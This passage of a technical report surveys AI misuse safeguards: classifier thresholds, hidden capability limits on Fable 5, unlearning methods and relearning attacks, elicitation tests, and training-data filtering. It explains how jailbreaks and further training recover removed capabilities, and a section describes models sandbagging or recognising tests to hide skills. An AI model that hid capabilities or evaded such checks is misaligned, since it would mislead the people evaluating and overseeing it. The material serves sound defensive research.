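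Moving from the loose setting to the middle one causes 5,000 extra refusals for each additional harmful request stopped, and moving from the middle to the strict setting causes about 167,000. Five thousand extra refusals is a small number if one answer could help someone make a biological weapon, but far too many if the answer only repeats what a free security scanner would find.

A second, slower check of the flagged requests can improve the trade-off. Suppose it clears 90% of the harmless requests that the middle setting flagged and 1% of the harmful ones. The service then refuses 5,000 harmless requests a day, as it would under the loose setting, but lets through two harmful ones instead of ten. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

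The developer can also look at a user's history. If it closes an account after three blocked requests, an attacker with an independent 1% chance of success on each try has about a 3% chance of succeeding before the account closes. But an innocent person who sends 20 requests a day would also reach three blocks in about a month. The developer should therefore consider how quickly the blocks accumulate, and have someone review the account before closing it. This kind of monitoring reduces users' privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

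False alarms do less damage if the user still gets an answer. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable 5's safeguards are triggered. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason, though customers can choose to have another model answer. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

That average combines kinds of work that differ widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 working alone. The safeguards therefore removed roughly 70% of the new model's lead over Opus 4.8, although the differences are small and the test is short. Biologists probably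 lost even more, because most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

### Astra's cyber functions and Grok's image editing

OpenAI combined several kinds of limit when it released GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Only a small group of testers would initially get its most advanced cyber functions, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. The group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the companies. It planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Because OpenAI set these limits before the release, no customer lost a function they had been using.

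For everyone else, OpenAI relied on several layers of safeguards. In its own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still have let through about one request in twelve, so OpenAI added classifiers and searched for abuse afterwards. It also set stricter limits for accounts it considered higher-risk.

A separate monitor looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself and can pause a task. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may then review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

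Fortune reported that OpenAI regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to loosen the limits. While the testers are anonymous, outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI chooses them for safety or business reasons.

Users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been getting it to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared nearly naked. Many of these images appeared on the social network X, which first responded in January 2026 by restricting image editing by its Grok account to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to identify but left the function available to anyone who paid. Later that month X said it would stop the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The second limit fitted the harm much better because it removed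 the abusive function and left other image editing alone. But Grok also had its own app and website, which a filter on the X account would not cover.

### Limits that users cannot see

Fable 5 users can see when Opus 4.8 has taken over a request about cybersecurity or biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, however, its restriction on help with building leading AI models was hidden from users. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the original *system card*, Anthropic's description of the model and its safety tests. According to the card, Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with, say, the systems used to train a large language model, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful.

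According to the card, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, add a *steering vector* (a pattern that shifts the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or attach a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but users could not tell when it applied.

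Anthropic was worried about helping other developers build powerful AI systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the terms would not stop customers who were willing to break them. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic later clarified that its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are almost useless. In a statement reproduced in a second post by Willison (2026), the company explained that it had hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer needs time to make it robust. Anthropic thought it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, release the model sooner and cause very few false alarms.

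The policy drew objections within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, was appalled that Anthropic could secretly take away tools he needed for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same kind of research, so the limits would increase its advantage over others while the most advanced AI continued to improve.

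Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said it would make the safeguards visible, as they already were for flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology. It warned that false alarms might increase while it refined the classifiers. It kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

Anthropic's point about probing has some force, because an attacker who sees every block can keep rewording the request until it gets through. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes let an intruder continue unaware to study what the intruder wants. But those teams watch a particular suspect, whereas Anthropic applied a general filter that would inevitably catch some innocent customers. On a service with 10 million requests a day, 0.03% is 3,000 requests.

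If a developer secretly weakens a model's answers instead of visibly refusing, an engineer may rely on a weakened answer rather than switch to another model, and won't know to appeal if the limit was applied by mistake. Hidden limits also make outside testing less reliable, because a tester can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or a safeguard has suppressed it. Anthropic says early prototypes of the method caused repeated reasoning failures.

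A developer can withhold much of what an attacker would want to know without misleading its customers. It can publish the categories it restricts and mark every blocked request, while keeping the classifier's training examples and exact threshold secret. Attackers could still probe the classifier, so the developer might have to delay the release until the classifier was robust enough.

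## Removing a capability from a trained model and testing that it is gone

Filters, account limits and restricted tools leave a dangerous skill in the model's weights, where a good enough jailbreak can still reach it. Unlearning tries to remove the skill by changing the weights, so that a jailbreak can't bring it back. Current methods can make a model fail a test on a dangerous subject while it does about as well as before on most others. In most experiments, however, a little further training has restored much of what the model seemed to have lost.

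### Why nobody can simply cut the skill out

A neural network spreads what it learns across its weights, so an engineer cannot delete a fact as they would delete an entry in a database. Every text in the training data shifts a vast number of weights slightly, and each of those weights also helps the model with unrelated texts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the knowledge in a language model as distributed and entangled. Deleting every weight that contributes to writing exploits would wreck the model's ability to read code, and deleting a few would leave most of the skill in place.

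The same overlap appears in a model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes a piece of text. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), different kinds of knowledge occupy overlapping regions of these activations, so a change aimed at one subject can also damage knowledge of others.

Skills are harder to isolate than facts. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely, describes *derived capabilities*, skills a model learns from particular examples but can apply far beyond them. A model trained on a thousand exploits may have learned to reason about how programs mishandle memory. If a developer stopped it from reciting those exploits, the model might still be able to write new ones.

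### Retraining from scratch as the standard

The surest way to remove a capability is to train a new model without the material it was learned from. Many researchers therefore judge unlearning by comparing the altered model with one retrained this way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), for example, defines unlearning as successful if the altered model behaves like one retrained on everything except the *forget set*, the material the developer wants removed.

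Retraining a leading model is slow and very expensive. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call it impractical to filter the enormous training data and start again. Unlearning instead trains the existing model briefly on a much smaller set of texts, and some methods adjust only a few of its layers.

Unlearning avoids the expense of retraining, but it gives less certainty that the information is gone. A retrained model learns from data with the excluded texts filtered out, though it may still reproduce some of their content if the filter missed a copy or if the missing facts can be inferred from others. Unlearning starts from weights already trained on those texts, so the developer has to show that the information is no longer there. Shankar and colleagues found that none of the methods they reviewed made a model equivalent to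 a retrained one. Developers usually can't compare the two directly, because they would first have to pay for the retraining they wanted to avoid.

Deeb and Roger give a precise definition of removal that doesn't mention retraining. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine training a model in our world and another in a world where the year was 1949, and then applying the same unlearning method to both. If the method removes the fact completely, nobody can tell from the weights which world a model came from. In the notation of information theory,

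*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the true answer, θ is the trained weights, *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that a model couldn't guess from general knowledge. Nobody can calculate *I* for a real model, but an experimenter can look for signs that it is above zero.

### Raising the loss on what the model should forget

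A language model assigns a probability, π(*x*), to any piece of text *x*. Ordinary training lowers the *loss*, −log π(*x*), which makes the training texts more probable. *Gradient ascent* does the opposite on the forget set by minimising

gradient ascent loss = average of log π(*x*) over the forget set

The trouble is that this quantity has no lower limit. As a text's probability approaches zero, its logarithm heads towards minus infinity, so training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text. The continued pushing damages the shared weights. Developers usually add a second term that rewards the model for still predicting a *retain set* of harmless text. *Gradient difference*, one version of this, minimises

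−(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)

where a larger α protects the harmless text more and forgets less.

Shankar and colleagues explain that gradient ascent moves the trained weights in a new direction instead of retracing the path they took during training. It leaves much of the model's internal representation of the subject intact.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) eases off as the model forgets. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its loss as

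NPO loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log *r*)

Here *r* is the probability the model now gives a text divided by the probability the original model gave it, β is a setting the developer chooses, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For a single text the expression simplifies to (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β). Taking its slope shows that NPO pushes a text's probability down with the same force as gradient ascent, multiplied by

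2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

At the start, *r* and the multiplier are both 1. If β is 0.5, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 once the text has become a hundred times less probable, and to about 0.02 once it has become ten thousand times less probable. This reduces unnecessary damage to the model, but NPO still acts on what the model outputs rather than on what it stores.

### Scrambling the activations

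Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, took a different approach called *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU). It leaves the model's outputs alone during training and interferes with its activations at one layer. Its two losses are

forget loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over words in hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over words in ordinary text

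and training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. Here *h*(*t*) is the altered model's activation for the word *t*, *h*₀(*t*) is the original model's, **u** is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and *c* sets how far to push. The double bars measure distance.

A real activation is a list of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let **u** be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* be 10, so the target is (6, 8). If a word in a virology protocol originally produces the activation (1, 2), its forget loss is 5² + 6² = 61, and training adjusts the weights until the word produces something near (6, 8). The later layers were trained on activations like (1, 2), so they can't use the new one properly. A word in an encyclopedia article that produces (2, 1) must keep producing it, because any change raises the retain loss. Li and colleagues needed to update only three layers.

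The researchers used biology papers and material from the code-sharing site GitHub as hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as ordinary text. They tested the result on their own question set, the *Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy* (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry and cost over $200,000 to write. Because publishing questions on weapon-making would itself be dangerous, the set covers knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material or is closely related to it. At least two experts checked each question. The researchers also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Both before and after unlearning, a model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute.

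RMU performed much better than earlier methods on three open-weight models. The test questions have four options each, so guessing scores 25%. MMLU is a broad exam in school, university and professional subjects.

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
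| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

These models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they weren't sure the benefit was worth the loss of general ability.

Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge hidden in the altered models. Simple classifiers trained to read answers from the models' activations did little better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the altered version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. But they acknowledged that a change to three layers might obscure the knowledge more than remove it. Deeb and Roger report that other researchers later jailbroke RMU models with attacks written by hand.

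### How the lost knowledge comes back

Further training is a harder test than prompting, because it can undo whatever blocks access to the knowledge. But it can also teach the knowledge again, so a correct answer afterward doesn't show that the knowledge was still in the model. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing facts that don't help a model guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made a model unlearn all of the facts, trained it further on most of them, and tested it only on the rest. Since the further training contained no information about the test facts, any improvement on those had to come from what was still in the weights.

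One study tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. When unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact, further training restored at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method.

The 88% figure includes answers the model could get right by guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model with the capability fully erased would still score about 25%, which is 42% of the original accuracy. Recovering to 88% of the original accuracy would mean a score of about 53%, so the model would have regained roughly four-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

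Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looked more robust for invented birthdays they had first taught the model than for facts it had learned in pre-training. An experiment that teaches a model something new just to remove it may therefore overstate how well a method removes dangerous knowledge, which models normally acquire in pre-training.

Later studies had similar results. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five common unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, on a 3-billion-parameter model. The unlearned models answered none of the forgotten questions correctly. After training on a tenth of the forgotten facts, the model that recovered the most scored over 60% on the rest. Most of the models also recovered some of the knowledge after training on harmless data. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own business could therefore revive a dangerous skill by accident.

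Very small networks let researchers see how further training can bring back an erased capability. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that had learned logical rules, where the researchers could find the weights behind each rule. They erased one rule, trained the network on unrelated rules, and measured how the relevant weights moved. The weights moved almost exactly back along the path the erasure had taken, rather than in a new direction that happened to make the rule recognisable again.

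Unlearning can still be useful for a hosted model, even if further training would restore the capability. Outsiders can't train weights that stay on the developer's servers, so unlearning helps if the altered model resists jailbreaks. Where customers may train their own versions, Li and colleagues suggest applying the unlearning after that training, just before the customer starts using the model. This gives no protection if someone steals the weights.

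### Why the knowledge is easy to revive, and what newer methods do about it

Most researchers now think that standard unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. Xiao and colleagues propose an explanation for why the hidden knowledge is so easy to recover. They looked at the directions in which a model's activations vary from one text to another. Most of the variation comes from a few *dominant components* common to many texts, and the rest comes from many *minor components* that carry details specific to particular texts.

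Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the dominant components. Further training then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, because almost any related text also varies along the same directions. Under a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that further training reverses is about

1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

where σ² is the amount of variation along the component, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. If *c*σ² is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one (invented values), ten steps reverse 99% of the change along the first and 5% along the second.

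Their method, *Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU), therefore ignores the dominant components when it calculates the forget loss, so training has to change the other components instead. They combined it with RMU and with *MLP Breaking*, which makes the outputs of certain layers as different as possible from the originals. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes common directions from each weight update. The results below are for WMDP's cybersecurity questions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

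| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after further training | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions. After further training, the RMU version had regained about 90% of the original's advantage over guessing, compared with about 20% for the best combination. On the biology questions, the best combination reached only 26.4%, against 64.0% for the original. This is progress, but MCU accounts for only part of it. Adding MCU to RMU alone made almost no difference in cybersecurity, and CIR produced much of the gain in the stronger combinations.

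Xiao and colleagues found similar benefits on two other models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They say they have not yet tested jailbreaks or *quantization*, a common way of compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely. Their further training also withheld the facts used in the final exam, but someone who has the dangerous material can teach it to the model again, and no form of unlearning prevents that.

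Another approach trains the model to withstand small changes to its weights. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that describe pictures and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. The method finds the small change in the weights that would most strongly restore the fault, and trains the model to behave well despite it. With an older method, the share of faulty descriptions in one model fell from 49.4% to 41.8%, then returned to 48.9% after further training on 140 examples. With the new method, it fell to 34.4% and was 34.6% after the further training. The new method was less effective in a second model, where the share rose from 37.3% to 45.8% after further training. Inventing objects is a tendency rather than a dangerous capability, and when Xiao and colleagues tried a related technique on hazardous knowledge, the improvement was inconsistent.

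*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) reports WMDP scores close to chance, with less damage to MMLU than aggressive unlearning causes. A score close to chance is weak evidence of removal by itself. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, and MMLU by less than a point, by redirecting activations while the model runs. The weights are unchanged, so the model still contains all the knowledge, yet it scores slightly lower on the test than it did after RMU.

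### Attack and defence use the same skills

Complete erasure would also remove knowledge that doctors and security engineers need. RMU preserved Zephyr-7B's knowledge of college biology and computer science but greatly reduced its scores in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to what Li and colleagues wanted to remove.

The overlap is even greater for a model that writes code. An engineer who finds a flaw has to work out whether an attacker could use it, and writing an exploit is often the most convincing way to do that. Running the exploit again after the repair shows whether the repair works. Removing the ability to write exploits from Claude Mythos Preview would take away much of what makes the model useful to the participants in Project Glasswing.

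A better retain set can help a little. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles because RMU worked better when the ordinary text was very different from the hazardous text. This gave the method no examples of virology or security knowledge worth keeping. They also published retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, hoping later methods could use them. But no choice of examples can separate harmful and harmless uses of the same skill, such as finding a flaw to attack it and finding it to fix it.

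Li and colleagues propose giving the unlearned model to ordinary users and the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers. This resembles Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though Anthropic used classifiers instead of unlearning. The developer would have to check who its approved customers are and keep the original weights, so the company would still have the capability after removing it from the public service.

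In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) choose what a model should keep, such as medicine or mathematics, and train it to forget everything else. They have the model generate text and train it to make its predictions on that text as close to random as possible, while ordinary training maintains its knowledge of the chosen subject. In four small models that kept medicine, jailbreaks worked between 10% and 53% of the time before this training and at most 0.3% of the time afterwards. The models still answered medical questions about as well as before. The jailbreak tests used only prompts, with no further training of the models.

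This suits a hospital that needs only a medical assistant, but it is of little use for a general coding model. The developer would have to list every harmless skill worth keeping, and would probably want to keep the security skills that attackers also use.

### Four tests of removal

A developer that claims to have removed exploit writing from a coding model should run at least four kinds of test, because each covers something the others miss.

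**Ordinary questions** show what a casual user can get from the model. Testers should vary the wording and format, because some methods teach a model to fail only on questions that look like the unlearning data. Deeb and Roger cite an early attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, in which changing the format of the questions recovered some of the knowledge. For exploits, testers should also run any code the model writes, since a multiple-choice score measures what the model knows about attacks and is weak evidence of whether it can carry one out. If the model will have web access in normal use, it should have it in the test too, because it may be able to look up facts it has lost.

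**Expert elicitation** means letting skilled people try to get the capability back without changing the weights. They should know which unlearning method the developer used and have time to adapt to it. Relying on automated attacks is risky because they failed against RMU where attacks written by hand succeeded. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as concealed by the model if some prompt, password or trigger brings it back, and as erased if only changing the weights does, though it accepts that light training can restore some of an erased capability.

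**Further training** tests whether the capability is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger's design works better for separate facts than for skills, because a model trained on one kind of exploit also learns something about others. To test for a skill, the testers need a similar model that never had it. If the unlearned model reaches a given standard with a tenth of the training that the comparison model needs, most of the skill was probably still there. A leading model may have no such comparison, and an older, weaker model is a poor substitute because it would learn more slowly anyway. The testers should also try several kinds of further training, since some removal methods make retraining slower without removing anything.

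**Checks for lost harmless skills** should concentrate on the subjects closest to what the developer removed, because a broad average can hide serious damage. MMLU has nearly 60 subjects, so if they count equally, a 25-point fall in computer security alone lowers the average by less than half a point. For a coding model, the developer should measure, before and after unlearning, how well it finds, explains and repairs flaws.

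The importance of the third test depends on who can train the model. A developer that keeps the weights secure and doesn't let customers train them may reasonably accept a model that passes the other three. Shankar and colleagues are stricter and regard true forgetting as the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge. No current method would meet that standard, so for now a hosted model still needs classifiers and monitoring after its developer has tried to remove a capability.

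### What a run of failures proves

Suppose expert testers try *n* times to get a working exploit and fail every time. As with a repaired jailbreak, the true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, independent of the others, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians set this equal to 5%:

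(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 attempts to elicit the removed capability all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/300, or 1%, by the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Thirty failures give a bound of about 10%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. A bound of one in a million would take about three million attempts, all of them failures.

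The attempts have to be independent. If the testers use ten prompts 30 times each, and each prompt either always works or never does, they have made only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%. The testers also have to recognise successes. If their automatic grader misses half of the working exploits, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%. The bound also applies only to attempts drawn at random from the kinds the testers made. An attacker looks for the attempt that works best, which the testers may not have thought of.

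All of this assumes that the model tries to do what the testers ask. A model may instead fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, because its training has rewarded it for appearing less capable or because someone has taught it to hide a skill until it receives a password. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would with a real user. If a model recognises a share *s* of the tests and deliberately fails those, only the others carry any information, and the bound becomes roughly

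3 / (*n*(1 − *s*))

as long as plenty of informative tests remain. If the model recognises 99% of 300 tests, only three remain, and the exact equation, (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05, gives a bound of about 63%.

| Share of 300 tests the model recognises and fails | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 63% |
| All | No bound |

The testers don't know *s*, and it may well be close to 100% if all their tests look alike, in which case running more of the same tests wouldn't help. They can make the tests harder to recognise by basing them on real requests and real software projects. They can also look for scores lower than guessing would give. A model that knows nothing should get about 100 of 400 four-option questions right by guessing. A model that gets only 60 right almost certainly recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them.

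Further training can also expose sandbagging, because it rewards the model for right answers. This method is less reliable if the model can keep failing on purpose throughout training.

A developer can also examine a model's activations directly. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, a readout of the activations detected knowledge that models were concealing, including models trained to sandbag. For models that had undergone the unlearning methods RMU or NPO, the readout fell to the level it showed for facts a model had never known. In other experiments, however, further training restored much of the knowledge that these two methods had suppressed. A low readout is therefore good evidence that a model isn't deliberately hiding an answer, but the developer still has to retrain a copy to find out whether the knowledge can come back.

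## Training a model so that a capability can be left out

Unlearning is hard because training has already spread the dangerous knowledge through the model's weights. A developer that plans ahead can keep dangerous texts out of the training data, or train the model to store what it learns from them in a part that can be deleted later. If the model already exists, the developer can make it unlearn the capability and then train a new model on its outputs. In small experiments, models produced in these three ways have resisted relearning much better than models that only went through unlearning. The three approaches work less well for skills such as hacking, because a model can learn those from harmless material.

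### Filtering the training data

In the most thorough public test of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. (This is a different O'Brien from the one who studied responses to dangers found after release.)

Their full filter has two stages. The first searches every training document for key terms, such as "pathogen", which a language model picked out of 24,453 biology documents related to biological weapons. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier that the researchers had trained on nearly 200,000 examples estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain hazardous knowledge, and the filter discarded those that scored above a threshold. Filtering took less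 than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, because the word search takes little computation and the classifier read only about 8% of the documents.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of those in the main phase of training.

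The researchers measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP, the test that Li and colleagues built for unlearning. They found that always picking the longest answer would score 46%, well above chance, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and on the multiple-choice version they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge in the filtered models.

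The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, whereas attackers could undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

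Ten thousand steps is not a high barrier in itself. The attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips, and the researchers concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect attackers to have most difficulty finding good training material. Even WMDP's fairly harmless material was expensive to produce, and dangerous texts would probably be harder to collect.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence survived an attack that combined further training with supplied text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model, though a capable model could still explain a paper that a novice couldn't follow.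 The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model, because the developer could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers only.

There seems to be no public replication on a larger model. Several leading developers say they filter training data for safety, but *Deep Ignorance* reported that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

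### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to study how filtering changes with scale. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a safe substitute for removing dangerous knowledge. Their filter removes individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a few useful sentences about a forbidden subject. For example, the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

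The classifier labels each token as medical or not. The training algorithm then ignores the model's predictions of medical tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaces the medical tokens with a blank marker, so they aren't part of the model's input.

At the largest size, the strict version of the filtering left the model about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, although some researchers had worried that a model has to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse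 questions about it.

Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. But they are measured against an unfiltered model of the same size, and a larger model learns more from whatever gets through the filter. If the factor stayed at 7,000, a filtered model trained with a million times the computing power of the largest model in the experiment would match an unfiltered one trained with about 140 times that model's computing power. The filtered model would probably still know a good deal of medicine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

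### Storing a capability where it can be deleted

Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. A looser filter would keep more of the useful biology but miss more hazardous documents.

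*Gradient routing* is an attempt to make these mistakes matter less. For each piece of training text, the training algorithm calculates a *gradient*, which records how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. It then adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Gradient routing blocks some of the weight changes made during training, depending on the text. Suppose a model has one general weight of 2 and one reserved weight of 1, a text on virology produces gradients of 0.3 and 0.5 for them, and the learning rate is 0.1. Ordinary training would change the weights to 1.97 and 0.95. If gradient routing sets the first gradient to zero, the general weight stays at 2 and only the reserved weight changes.

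Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used this idea to remove capabilities from language models in three steps:

1. They added new neurons to certain layers of an untrained model.
2. They trained the model on all the data, but on selected words in the unwanted texts they reduced or reversed the learning in the original parts of those layers. The new neurons therefore did most of the learning from those words.
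3. They deleted the new neurons and briefly trained the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

A test on children's stories treated those that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. When the researchers labelled only some of the unwanted stories, gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering out the labelled stories did, but it also harmed the model's performance on other stories more.

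Cloud and colleagues call the likely reason *absorption*. Once the reserved neurons have learned something about forests from the labelled stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. The rest of the model then has less error to correct, so it learns less about forests. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's activations. The words most closely associated with that position afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

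Another test of the method used a 700-million-parameter model and routed only 20 words related to virology. At first, deleting the reserved neurons hurt the model's performance on ordinary text more than on hazardous biology. After a short repair and some retraining on two hazardous documents, the loss on hazardous biology was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, while the loss on ordinary text was only 0.03 higher. The gap is modest, but 20 words provide very little guidance for the training.

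### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellowship programme developed a version called *selective gradient masking*. It reserves a small share of the neurons in every layer and divides the training data into three groups.

| Training text | What happens during training | Which weights learn |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly about the unwanted subject | The algorithm blocks changes to the general weights | Reserved weights only |
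| Clearly harmless | The algorithm switches the reserved weights off | General weights only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Ordinary training | Both |

Switching off the reserved weights on harmless text teaches the model to manage without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero.

To measure the effect of bad labels, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. This share was smaller in larger models, although even the largest model they tested was tiny.

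A more realistic test used Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The researchers tried to remove knowledge of biology and compared masking with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. Masking needed about 5% or 6% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

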